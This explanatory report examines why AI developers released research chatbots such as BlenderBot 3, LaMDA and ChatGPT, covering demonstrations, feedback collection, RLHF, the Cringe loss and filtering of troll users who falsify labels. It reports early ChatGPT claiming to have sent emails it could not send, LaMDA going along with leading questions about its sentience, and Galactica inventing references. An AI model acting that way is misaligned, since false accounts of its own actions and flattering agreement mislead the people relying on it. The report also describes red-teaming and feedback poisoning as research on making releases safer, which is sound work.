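# Why AI developers release research chatbots to the public: showing capabilities, collecting data and finding failures

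## What a research chatbot release is, and what developers said it was for

A research chatbot is a program that holds conversations in ordinary language and that its developer opens to the public as an experiment, without yet calling it a finished product. The developer usually stores the conversations and studies them. In the second half of 2022, Meta released a research chatbot called BlenderBot 3, Google released LaMDA inside an app called AI Test Kitchen, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. All three companies warned users that their chatbots sometimes made false or offensive statements, and gave research reasons for releasing them anyway.

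Those reasons are the developers' stated goals, the ones they gave in public, and may or may not be what settled the decision. Judging them takes some knowledge of how chatbots are made, because several concern the data used to train the next one.

### How a language model becomes a chatbot

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. BlenderBot 3 had 175 billion weights and LaMDA had 137 billion. In the first stage of training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls pre-training, the developer feeds the model a huge body of text, and a learning algorithm changes the weights when the model predicts badly. Google used 1.56 trillion words for LaMDA, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen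 machine learning app* (2022). The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage but may follow a question with another question instead of an answer.

Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training that turns the base model into a chatbot. According to OpenAI's launch announcement for ChatGPT (2022), people the company calls AI trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with data from InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions, and trained the new model to imitate the combined data.

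OpenAI then took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them by quality. It used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that scores a reply by how highly people would probably rank it. OpenAI then trained the chatbot further to write replies that scored well, and repeated the cycle several times. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini among the models that benefited from it.

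None of this requires a public release. Trainers ranked replies for ChatGPT before anyone outside could use it, and a developer can keep collecting rankings this way for as long as it pays for them. But Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3*, the technical report on Meta's chatbot, that data from paid crowdworkers does not scale up well enough and may not reflect the interests of organic users, the members of the public who chat because they want to. However, a thumbs down from one of these users carries less information than a trainer's ranking, because it marks one reply as bad without identifying a better one.

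The chatbot that Meta described as learning from its users did not update its weights during conversations, which were material for a later model. Shuster and colleagues put an asterisk on "continually" in their subtitle and explained in a footnote that training would happen in large batches. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the announcement for general readers, presented a new learning algorithm, Director, which combines the language model's predictions with a classifier trained on examples of good and bad replies. According to the technical report, the released version did not use Director yet.

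### The five goals

A usable definition comes from Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, a study of interface design (HCI stands for human-computer interaction). They have in mind advanced text-based conversational agents, built on large language models, that developers release to the public as an interactive experience. ChatGPT, BlenderBot and LaMDA are their examples. What they treat as crucial is that research goals lie behind the release. The goals vary, but they usually include these:

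- Showing what a new model can do, in order "to impress, or increase research transparency".
- Collecting conversation logs, the stored text of what user and chatbot said to each other, as material for improving the model.
- Collecting explicit feedback, the judgements that users give on purpose, such as a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
- Finding safety failures, along with good and bad uses that nobody planned for and that come to light only when many people try the system.
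- Running better experiments, such as A/B tests, in which the developer gives randomly chosen users different versions of a system and compares the results.

The first item combines two motives that can conflict. A company that wants to impress people will show its model at its best, while transparency means letting them see the rest as well. Logs build up as people chat, but explicit feedback, such as a rating, requires users to stop and judge.

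The last two items stem from a complaint about laboratory testing. Behrooz and colleagues wrote that limited, "clinical" evaluation was proving unreliable as chatbots improved. People who use a chatbot in their own surroundings, for their own purposes, might give a better estimate of what it can do and find its limits more thoroughly, including the ways around its safety mechanisms.

This list comes from insiders, since nine of the eleven authors had also worked on BlenderBot 3. They said they would not debate whether such releases are right. The list covers only research goals, so it leaves out winning customers and keeping up with a rival.

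Because a research chatbot is defined by its purpose, the same software can later become a product, as ChatGPT did. On its current help page, OpenAI still invites users to click thumbs down on a wrong answer, and it may train its models on the conversations of individual users who have not opted out. Data collection alone therefore doesn't distinguish a research release from a commercial product.

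### Ways of giving people access

Opening a chat page is only one way to let outsiders use a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, based on systems announced from 2018 to 2022. They range from fully closed systems, which only the developer can use, to fully open ones, where anyone can download every part, including the training data. Gopher, a language model from Google's sister company DeepMind, was fully closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a related term, internal deployment, for a developer's use of a system in its own work.

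A chat page falls in between, under what Solaiman calls hosted access. ChatGPT is one of Solaiman's examples. The model stays on the developer's servers, and outsiders can do little more than enter text and read the output. This lets people with no technical training try the system, but it limits what independent researchers can find out. It is also convenient for the developer, because every message passes through its own machines and it can change the model or switch it off at any time.

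A developer can instead sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers build their own products that send requests to the model. OpenAI first released GPT-3 this way. The developer can still track what customers do and cap how much they use, but it sees the model used inside someone else's application.

Releasing the weights gives up that control. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately without sharing their data, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that nobody can recall the files afterwards. Published weights give other researchers far more to examine than a chat page does, but they give the developer no conversation logs, so the choice of access affects which goals a release can serve.

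A developer can also limit access to selected people, which Solaiman treats as a separate decision from the technical form of the release. This works fairly well on a hosted system, because the developer can revoke accounts. Limits on downloadable files are less reliable, because people who have the files can share them. A staged release widens access in steps, typically from staff to chosen testers to the public. OpenAI used a variant in 2019, when it published four versions of its GPT-2 language model over nine months, each larger than the last, and studied the risks in between. Stability AI planned something similar for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

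Meta used several of these forms at once for BlenderBot 3. People who met age and country restrictions could chat with it on a web page. Anyone could download the two smaller versions, of 3 billion and 30 billion weights, but researchers had to apply for the largest because Shuster and colleagues expected the potential for misuse to grow with size. Meta also published the training code and a logbook of the largest model's fine-tuning. Shuster and colleagues said they released the weights so that others could reproduce the research and to avoid the environmental impact of training such a model again. They said they opened the chat page to reach people outside the AI community and to study how interaction could improve the model.

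### Three releases of 2022

| | BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen (Google) | ChatGPT (OpenAI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened | 5 August | 25 August | 30 November |
| Who could use it | Adults in the United States | Small groups from a waiting list, at first in the United States on Android phones | Anyone with an OpenAI account, free of charge |
| Scope | Almost any topic | Three set tasks | Almost any topic, with refusals |
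| Warning to users | Possible untrue or offensive statements; for research and entertainment only | Not a finished product; possible inaccurate or inappropriate replies | Possible incorrect, misleading or biased content; not meant to give advice |
| Ways to give feedback | Thumbs, a reason for each dislike, free text | Four labels for each reply | Ratings, a feedback form, a contest |

Visitors to the BlenderBot 3 page first had to confirm that they were over 18, acknowledge that the chatbot might say untrue or offensive things, and agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. The terms they accepted also allowed Meta to publish selected conversations after removing identifying details. Users could untick a box on the chat page if they did not want to share the conversation with researchers.

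Of the three developers, Meta AI named the widest set of goals. It wrote that the demo was "not just showcasing our research; it's also part of the research". It wanted conversations and ratings from outside the laboratory, which it promised to share with other researchers, and it received tens of thousands of conversations within days. Meta also called the live demo its most stringent safety test and planned to compare later versions of the model with earlier ones. It ran a small advertising campaign to bring in the first users.

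Google moved more cautiously. It announced AI Test Kitchen in May and opened a waitlist in August, according to 9to5Google's *Google opens AI Test Kitchen waitlist registration as gradual US rollout starts* (2022). The people it admitted could use LaMDA only through three demos, not in open conversation. In one, users named a place and the model helped them imagine it. In another, they named a goal and the model split it into smaller tasks. The third was a chat only about dogs, which tested whether LaMDA would stay on the subject when a user tried to change it.

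By then Google had already tested the model in two rounds. When the app reached New Zealand later that year, Google wrote that staff had tested LaMDA internally over the previous year and that it had then brought in people for red-teaming, deliberate attempts to make a model fail before release. The red-teamers found more harmful outputs, some of them subtle. Google added filters, said that these had reduced the risk but not removed it, and called outside feedback the next and most helpful step. Users could mark each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. Google would not link the ratings to users' accounts and would use them "to improve and develop our future products". This purpose was more commercial than Meta's, and Google did not promise to publish the data.

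OpenAI opened ChatGPT with far fewer restrictions. At launch, The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* contrasted it with LaMDA's test environment and with Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind had built but withheld for security reasons. OpenAI called the release a research preview, a label developers use for an unfinished system meant for learning. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it that day as "very much a research release".

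OpenAI began its announcement by saying it wanted users' feedback and hoped to learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. It already knew that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, changed its answer when a user rephrased the question, wrote too much, guessed what people meant instead of asking, and occasionally followed harmful instructions. The company hoped to hear about "issues that we are not already aware of". It described the release as part of what it called iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and using what it learns from each to prepare the next. It said that lessons from GPT-3 and the programming model Codex had shaped the safety measures for this release.

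*Appendix 2*, a supplement to a journal article, reproduces ChatGPT's three opening screens, which gave users a shorter explanation of the release. OpenAI said its goal was to get outside feedback to improve its systems and make them safer. It warned that its AI trainers might review conversations, and asked people not to share sensitive information. The screens had buttons for moving forward and back, but none for keeping a conversation out of review.

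OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022) offered prizes for reports of bad outputs. Adults with a ChatGPT account could enter until the end of December, and up to twenty winners would each receive $500 in credits for OpenAI's API. Three OpenAI employees would judge the entries on three equally weighted criteria: insight into harms that could arise unintentionally in real use, novelty, and ideas for getting feedback from a wider circle of people. The first criterion would break ties. OpenAI was thus asking mainly about accidents in ordinary use, and less about tricks for getting past the safeguards. Winners could not exchange the credits for cash, so the prize would have suited programmers better than most other users.

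Google, Meta and OpenAI all wanted to show a model to the public and collect ratings of it. Meta and OpenAI also told users that people might read their conversations, while Google mentioned only the ratings in its New Zealand post. The companies said little publicly about experiments that compare versions of a chatbot. Meta came closest with its plan to evaluate successive versions, and neither Google nor OpenAI mentioned A/B tests in its announcement.

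Each goal also requires something different from the public. Showing a chatbot's capabilities requires a wide audience, most of which Google gave up by putting LaMDA behind a waiting list and limiting it to three tasks. Collecting data requires users' consent, especially if the developer plans to publish the data. Meta, which had promised to do so, therefore needed its terms and tick box, while OpenAI, which had made no such promise, used only a notice. Safety testing requires people who notice problems and take the trouble to report them. They are hard to find even among willing users, some of whom told Behrooz and colleagues that they did not want to interrupt a conversation to rate it. OpenAI offered prizes to attract such people. Meta had its users promise not to provoke offensive replies, which helps keep a dataset clean but rules out the first thing a safety tester would try.

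## Showing what a model can do

Behrooz and colleagues put impressing people and research transparency in the same item of their list, but transparency requires more than an audience. A demo has impressed people if they come away thinking more highly of the model or the company behind it, which the developer can roughly measure by visitor numbers and press coverage. It has made research more transparent if outsiders can learn something the developer did not pick out for them, such as how often the model gets facts wrong. One test of transparency is whether people who have used the model can better predict how it will respond to a new question.

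Advertising a chatbot is similar to using it to impress people, but its success is measured by sales. A laboratory with nothing to sell may still want to impress recruits, investors or other researchers. Some developers also want society to get used to AI before more capable systems arrive. That is a safety argument, and it applies whether or not the demo impresses anyone.

Behrooz and colleagues thought transparency would also require education and explanation. In the chatbot they studied, users could click on a message to learn how the system produced it, or open a page listing what the chatbot had stored about them and itself.

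### What a chat adds to a score

A benchmark score is a model's average result on a fixed set of test questions that somebody else chose. Few people can tell from that score whether the model could explain a letter from their bank or fix their code. In an open chat, they can ask it to do so, and ask again if the answer is poor.

ChatGPT is the clearest case, because OpenAI's customers already had access to similar technology. In the podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, told Dwarkesh Patel that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had finished training at the beginning of 2022. OpenAI was offering instruction-following models through its API, and it released a new one shortly before ChatGPT. Schulman thought that anyone who put a chat interface on that new model would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT, although the model was less accurate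 about facts and its own limits. Programmers could therefore have seen most of ChatGPT's abilities before its release, but hardly anyone else could until OpenAI put the chatbot on a public web page.

The page was only part of the reason for the model's success, since OpenAI had also trained it specifically for chat. Schulman said this made the trainers' job easier because they had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should behave, whereas completing a text "helpfully" was a vague task.

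ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, also gave the public a poor idea of what OpenAI had in the laboratory. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and Schulman recalled that the first fine-tuned versions excited the staff but were too unreliable to release. People could not find out what a chatbot could do by asking it, either. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email, although they had no way to send one, until Schulman's team added roughly 30 training examples that explained such limits.

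### Meena and LaMDA: results without a demo

Almost three years before ChatGPT, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) introduced Google's chatbot Meena in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. Meena had 2.6 billion weights and was trained on public social media conversations. Crowdworkers held about 100 conversations with each of several chatbots, always starting with "Hi!". For every reply, crowdworkers judged whether it made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense almost anywhere, so it usually isn't specific. Meena averaged 79% across the two measures, compared with 86% for people.

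In evaluating its chatbot Meena, Google counted replies that seemed factually wrong as not making sense, but it left a separate measure of accuracy to later work. It published a sample chat about cows studying bovine sciences at Harvard but withheld a demo because of what Adiwardana and Luong called challenges with safety and bias.

Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had helped build a chatbot at Google, asked the company to give outside researchers access to it and later to open a public demo. Executives refused, at least once on the grounds that the chatbot fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 to found Character Technologies, which lets users create chatbots that play characters. A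 Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product people could safely use every day.

Meanwhile, Google kept demonstrating the chatbot, by then renamed LaMDA, without letting the public use it. At its developer conference in May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. Google's announcement, *LaMDA*, called the model a breakthrough and said that minimising risks such as bias and misuse was the highest priority.

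A later example indicates how little such a display can prove. In *LaMDA*, a post on Google's research blog, Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) printed a conversation in which the model played Mount Everest and gave correct facts about the mountain. The caption called it "cherry-picked, but real". In the technical paper on the model, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers talk to the same character and check its statements with a search system. The crowdworkers judged 65% of the replies helpful. In about 30% of replies, LaMDA gave facts that the crowdworkers could not trace to any known source. If such replies occurred at random, about one in four conversations with four replies would contain none, so Google would not have had to search long to find one.

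The paper therefore did more for transparency than the showpiece did, though far fewer people would read it. Outsiders still could not repeat the measurement because they had no access to the model.

AI Test Kitchen let the public try LaMDA, but only through a waiting list and on three set tasks. Even in the most open-ended task, a chat about dogs, LaMDA kept to the character of a tennis ball, according to a reviewer for Gizmodo Australia. Google said it wanted to give people a taste of what was becoming possible. It also described some flaws its testers had found. LaMDA could stereotype people by gender or cultural background, though users were unlikely to discover this while talking about dogs. It also sometimes failed to respond because it could not tell a harmless message from a hostile one.

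### Galactica: warnings next to promises

In November 2022 Meta opened a demo of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and reference works. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) reported in *Galactica* that the model scored 68.2% on a test of equations, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. They thought such results showed the potential for language models to become "a new interface for science". According to VentureBeat (2023), Meta promoted the model as able to summarise academic literature, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles.

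Users soon posted articles by Galactica that sounded authoritative but had no research behind them. Vice described references that named real authors but led to nonexistent papers. It also quoted a researcher who had got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", probably because of automatic filters. Meta took the demo down after three days.

Ross Taylor, the lead author, later wrote in a comment reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison that the demo carried four disclaimers about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. He said an overstretched team of eight had released a base model without checks, assuming in good faith that visitors would want to see what it could do, "warts and all". The team had also hoped to learn what scientific questions people would ask, but journalists asked about other subjects, and Taylor conceded that the team should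 have known better.

Joelle Pineau, who ran AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat a year later that Galactica was never meant to be a product and that the gap between people's expectations and the state of the research had been too big. But Meta had helped create those expectations. A visitor who reads that a model can write scientific articles but may make things up has to guess which statement matters more.

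Galactica failed to impress people, but it did more for transparency, because outsiders took only days to expose a weakness that was hard to see in the benchmark scores. Closing the demo mainly affected people without technical skills, because the model's code remained available, as The Conversation noted.

The episode also led Meta to restrict access to its next major language model, Llama. When Meta released it in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get access. Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, said this was because of the vitriol over Galactica. An embarrassing demo may thus inform the public about one model but lead the developer to restrict access to the next.

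### Showing one result, and showing a feeling

In May 2024, Anthropic gave the public a much narrower demonstration, an altered version of Claude 3 Sonnet called Golden Gate Claude, which was available for 24 hours. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, had found a pattern of internal activity that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and they strengthened it. The altered model steered almost any conversation towards the bridge, and when people asked what it looked like, it tended to describe itself as the bridge.

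The demo suited the claim unusually well. Anthropic said it could find a concept inside a model and change the model's behaviour by turning that concept up, and anyone could see the effect by asking a question of their own. People were unlikely to mistake the result for a finished product. But visitors could not adjust other concepts or check how the researchers had found this one. To check the method, they needed the technical paper, which Anthropic had published the same week.

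OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released as a research preview in February 2025, was harder to judge. OpenAI said it wanted to better understand the model's strengths and limitations and was still exploring what it could do. Sam Altman warned that it would not lead on benchmarks but praised what it was like to talk to. People could only see that quality, if it was real, by talking to the model, and a feeling of talking to someone thoughtful is very hard to check. By then, showing a model was largely the same as selling it, and at first only subscribers paying $200 a month could try GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT.

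### How a conversation misleads

In the best-known case of someone overestimating a chatbot, Google engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, or capable of feeling. He had begun talking to it in autumn 2021 to test it for discriminatory or hateful language. Tiku (2022), in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, made his claim public in the Washington Post in June 2022. By then, two senior people at Google had investigated and dismissed the claim, and the company had put Lemoine on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. It later fired him. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, reported that AI researchers overwhelmingly thought Lemoine was wrong.

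The main evidence was *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), a long interview that Lemoine and a collaborator pieced together from several sessions. They edited some of their own questions for readability but none of LaMDA's answers. The bigger problem is their leading questions. Near the start, for example, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA agreed. It also said it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, although it had neither.

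Tiku got a different answer when she asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It said no and called itself a dialogue agent. Lemoine explained that Tiku had never treated LaMDA like a person, so it had given the answer it thought she wanted. But the same explanation would account for everything LaMDA had told Lemoine. A model that has learned to continue conversations plausibly will often go along with the premise of a question, so its answers are poor evidence for or against its having an inner life.

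Lemoine knew much more about LaMDA than a visitor to a public demo would, so a notice saying "this is a machine" is probably weak protection. Thoppilan and colleagues had written months earlier that people apply social expectations to humanlike systems even when they know the systems are machines. News coverage can strengthen the effect. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) identified wording in the Post's story that implied more of a mind than the technical description of LaMDA supported, starting with the phrase "artificially intelligent chatbot generator".

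A chatbot's appearance can change how people judge its abilities. Behrooz and colleagues had 40 people each chat with the same chatbot for 10 to 20 minutes, and showed half of them a simple abstract face on the screen. Those who saw the face rated the chatbot's emotional awareness at 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.5 for those who didn't, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Most participants did not think the face had affected them.

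People who saw the face also found the chat more engaging and seemed slightly less interested in the explanations of individual messages, though the second difference was small enough to be chance. If that difference is real, the two halves of the goal conflict, because a more engaging demo makes people less inclined to look into how it works. Participants mostly wanted an explanation when a reply was nonsensical or plainly wrong, and fluent falsehoods of the kind Galactica produced don't have those obvious signs of error.

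### What users can correct

But keeping LaMDA closed did not prevent this confusion. Readers had an edited transcript and a denial from Google, but could not try the model. With an open chat page, thousands of people could have asked LaMDA Tiku's question, then Lemoine's, and seen the answer change. Galactica's users tested Meta's claims in much the same way, faster than reviewers of a scientific paper would have.

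This works best for people who can recognise a bad answer. A specialist will notice an invented paper in their own field, but a student may well miss the error and cite it. It also works better for showing that a failure is possible than for showing how common it is. A screenshot shows only that a model produced an output once, and people have reasons to share the brilliant or absurd ones, just as Google had reasons to choose its Everest conversation. Somebody has to check many ordinary replies to learn which kind is typical, and a developer that has already done so could display the error rate next to the text box.

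## Collecting conversations and feedback for training

A developer that pays people to talk to its chatbot also decides what they talk about, for example by asking them to discuss a hobby, play a character or ask something that requires a web search. People who use a chatbot for their own reasons raise other subjects and write in other ways. A model fine-tuned on the paid conversations can therefore do well on those and badly with the public, because its training data have a different distribution from the messages it will receive. This argument was part of Meta AI's case for releasing BlenderBot 3.

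### A test in a fantasy game

Meta's researchers had tested the argument two years earlier in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020). They released a free text-based game called LIGHT, in which players acted as characters in a fantasy world and talked to other characters controlled by a model. A second model awarded players stars for staying in character. The game attracted more than 13,000 players, who wrote about 231,000 messages. An earlier project had paid 1,052 crowdworkers to write about 111,000 messages set in the same world.

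To compare the two sources, the researchers had models pick the real next line of a player's conversation from 20 candidates. With equal amounts of training data, a model trained on players' conversations picked correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 80.6% for one trained on crowdworkers'. Each player message also cost about a fifth as much as a crowdworker's, because Meta paid only for advertising. Reaching 80.6% accuracy cost more than eight times as much with crowdworker data as with player data.

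A model trained on players' conversations has an obvious advantage when tested on players' conversations, which is the point of the distribution argument. A further result supports that argument. Over three rounds of training, Shuster and colleagues added players' messages to the crowdworkers', and the new data helped mainly with players' conversations. Accuracy on those rose from 81.6% to 87.6%, while accuracy on crowdworkers' conversations rose only from 87.1% to 87.7%.

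Players used "ur" 93 times as often as crowdworkers, "smiles" 13 times as often and "stab" 8.5 times as often. Crowdworkers wrote more about peasants, fields and the harvest.

LIGHT's model can learn by imitating the players, because both sides of the conversation play characters. Most chatbots can't learn this way. An assistant's users, for example, give instructions that it is supposed to carry out, so its developer has to work out which of the assistant's own replies were good.

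### Three kinds of evidence

Users rarely say in a conversation whether they are satisfied, and explicit feedback covers only the replies they rate. Developers can also infer satisfaction from what users do next, which researchers call implicit feedback. For example, someone who asks for a shorter version probably found the first one too long.

Inferring dissatisfaction from users' follow-up messages misses many cases. In *WildFeedback* (2024), a GPT model that did this found only 48% of the cases that people had found, although 83% of the cases it flagged were correct. The people did not agree especially well with each other.

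Meta collected logs and explicit feedback from BlenderBot 3. It later published both with a detailed account of what they were useful for, which makes BlenderBot 3 an unusually well-documented case.

### What BlenderBot 3's users provided

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) released over 353,000 conversations from people who had agreed to share them. The conversations contained more than 6.2 million messages from both sides and over 155,000 pieces of feedback. The researchers used the data to train a new model, BlenderBot 3x. For their experiments, they used the about 228,000 conversations collected from BlenderBot 3's launch on 5 August 2022 to 17 November.

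In this subset, 31% of users rated at least one message, but together they rated fewer than one in twenty of the chatbot's messages. Likes and dislikes were about equally common. Most dislikes were for replies that users called nonsensical or off topic. Users marked about one reply in a thousand as inappropriate.

Xu and colleagues estimated that about 30% of participants tried to provoke the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier, a model that detects offensive text, flagged more than 5% of its messages. They admitted that this threshold was fairly arbitrary. Lowering it to 2% raised the share of adversarial conversations from 26% to 42%, and lowering it to 1% raised the share to 47%.

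The share also depended on how people had heard about the chatbot. Early users who came through Meta's advertising were much less hostile. After the launch made the news, many visitors wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook, or Meta and its chief executive. A public release therefore collects data from whoever turns up. For BlenderBot 3, that included many people drawn by press coverage, who may not be much like the users of a later product.

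To measure quality, the researchers paid crowdworkers to judge about 23,000 messages from conversations with BlenderBot 3 as good or bad. Three people judged each message and the majority decided. In a general sample of conversations, the crowdworkers approved of 83% of the chatbot's messages but only 66% of the users'. In adversarial conversations the figures were 77% and 46%, so learning to talk like its users would have made the chatbot worse.

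### How much a click is worth

The crowdworkers also judged messages that users had already rated, which shows how informative the users' ratings are. The last column of this table compares the odds that a rated message was good with the odds for a message that no user had rated.

| What the user did | Share that crowdworkers judged good | Odds compared with no rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rating | 82.5% | |
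| Liked it | 89.7% | 1.8 times higher |
| Disliked it as off topic | 38.4% | 7.6 times lower |
| Disliked it as inappropriate | 45.8% | 5.6 times lower |
| Disliked it as nonsensical | 53.2% | 4.1 times lower |
| Disliked it for another reason | 70.5% | 2.0 times lower |

A developer learns little from a thumbs up, because the message was probably good anyway, and far more from a thumbs down with a reason. The reason "off topic" changes the odds that the message was good almost four times as much as "other" does, so asking users to pick a reason was worth the extra click.

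Still, a thumbs down doesn't prove that a reply was bad. The crowdworkers approved of about 49% of the messages that users had disliked, weighted by how often users gave each reason. It isn't clear who was right in these cases, because a crowdworker reading a transcript can miss what the user wanted, and a user may reject a sensible reply out of boredom or irritation. By the crowdworkers' standards, a developer that trained its model to avoid every disliked reply would be discouraging good replies about half the time.

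### Finding the users to ignore

Some users also give false ratings on purpose. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how to detect these users. They took messages that crowdworkers had correctly labelled as safe or unsafe, assigned them to imaginary users and corrupted some of the labels. In the main experiment, half the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels. A classifier trained on everyone's labels made errors 31% of the time, compared with 4% when all the users were honest.

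The detection method uses cross-validation. The researchers split the data into several parts, trained a classifier on all but one, and had it predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeated this for every part, then compared each user's labels with these independent predictions. A single disagreement might be an honest mistake or a classifier error, but a user who repeatedly disagrees with the classifier is suspicious.

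The simplest remedy, deleting every label that the classifier disputed, reduced the error rate to 19%. Deleting all the data from suspicious users was less effective, at 23%, because even trolls label some messages correctly. The best method removed the worst users entirely and deleted disputed labels from the rest, which reduced the error rate to 12%. With perfect knowledge of which labels were false, it would have been 8%.

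Ju and colleagues also tried a softer version, which gives each message a score for trustworthiness:

score = α × (trust in this label) + (1 − α) × (average trust in the user's other labels)

Trust in a label is the probability that the classifier assigns to it. If a user marks a message as safe and the classifier gives a 90% chance that it is unsafe, trust in the label is 10%. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each message gets compared with the user's record. The researchers tested this method on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3's users, using a safety classifier's score for each message in place of trust in a label. The method identified bad messages more accurately than judging each message alone.

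None of these methods worked against "gaslight trolls", who write only subtly offensive messages and mark them all as safe. These trolls caused an error rate of 21% when no method was used, and the three methods that took users' records into account raised it to between 28% and 38%. The classifier was never trained on such a message with a correct label, so it had little basis for identifying the false ones.

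Filtering out suspicious users helped only slightly on BlenderBot 3's real ratings. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on users' likes and dislikes, and it agreed with crowdworkers on 80.7% of test messages without filtering and 82.0% with it. One explanation is that few users rated messages dishonestly, since even people who insult a chatbot may rate it honestly. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81% of the messages users liked, 77% of those they left unrated and 36% of those they marked off-topic.

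### Paid labels and public conversations

The reward model also allows a direct comparison of users' clicks with paid labels. Training on about 80,000 user ratings gave 80.7% accuracy, while training on 1,931 messages labelled by crowdworkers gave 82.5%. With about 19,000 crowdworker-labelled messages, accuracy reached 88.8%, and adding all the user ratings raised it to only 88.9%. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers, because each of their labels normally combined three opinions and they also labelled the test messages. Even so, the gap is very large, since the model trained on user ratings was less accurate despite having more than forty times as many labels.

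This weakens the case for collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public more than it weakens the case for a public release. The paid crowdworkers labelled messages from public conversations, which Meta could only get by letting people talk to the chatbot. Meta mainly got conversations from the release, and it got most of its information about which replies were good from the crowdworkers.

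### Learning from bad replies

Ordinary training makes each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in a text more likely, which works for good replies. Training should make a bad reply less likely, but a thumbs down doesn't provide a better reply to imitate.

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, let the model itself suggest an alternative. At each position in the bad reply, their method takes the tokens that the model currently considers most likely, leaves out the one that actually appeared, and draws one of the others at random, favouring the likelier ones. It then compares the model's scores for the two tokens:

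loss = log(1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

Here *b* is the score of the token in the bad reply and *a* is the score of the alternative. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the bad token's score is 3 points higher, the loss is 3.05 and training strongly lowers that score relative to the alternative. If it is 3 points lower, the loss is only 0.05 and training barely changes it. The full training objective adds this loss, multiplied by a number the developer chooses, to the ordinary loss on good replies.

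The model's alternative may also be bad, and the method penalises every token in the reply, including harmless ones. Even so, Adolphs and colleagues improved their results further by repeating the process. The trained model wrote new replies, a classifier labelled them good or bad, and the researchers trained the model again on the enlarged set.

### What the training achieved

Xu and colleagues first compared ways of using the data on the smallest version of BlenderBot 3. Before any new training, the reward model classified 83.3% of the chatbot's replies as good. Training the chatbot to imitate users' messages lowered this share to 79.0%, and training it to imitate all of the chatbot's own messages raised it only to 84.2%. Applying the Cringe loss directly to the messages users had rated raised it to 85.1%.

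The large gains came when the reward model labelled all the chatbot's messages, rated or not, as good or bad. This gave 90.4% after one round and 94.5% after a second. A reward model trained only on users' clicks did almost as well, with 89.5% after one round, so a developer that couldn't afford crowdworkers would still have benefited from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

These scores are partly circular, because a reward model both labelled the training data and scored the results. So the researchers also measured how many words the replies shared with reference replies from members of their laboratory. One round of training raised this word-overlap score from 16.5 to 17.5 with the full reward model, but only to 16.8 with the one trained on clicks alone.

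They then trained the largest version for three rounds. Crowdworkers judged replies in 213 conversations not used to train the reward model, and approved of 85.3% of the original model's replies and 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's. In a smaller comparison, live users liked 3.47% of the new model's messages, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%. They marked slightly more of its messages as nonsensical or repetitive, but these numbers were tiny.

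The improvement looks real, but it didn't all come from the public's conversations. Before the second round, the researchers added rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation. They also didn't train a full-sized model with the same methods on an equal number of paid conversations, so the experiment can't show how much better the public ones were. The closest test used the small model, which scored 82.9% when the Cringe loss was applied to existing public dialogue datasets, slightly below the starting point.

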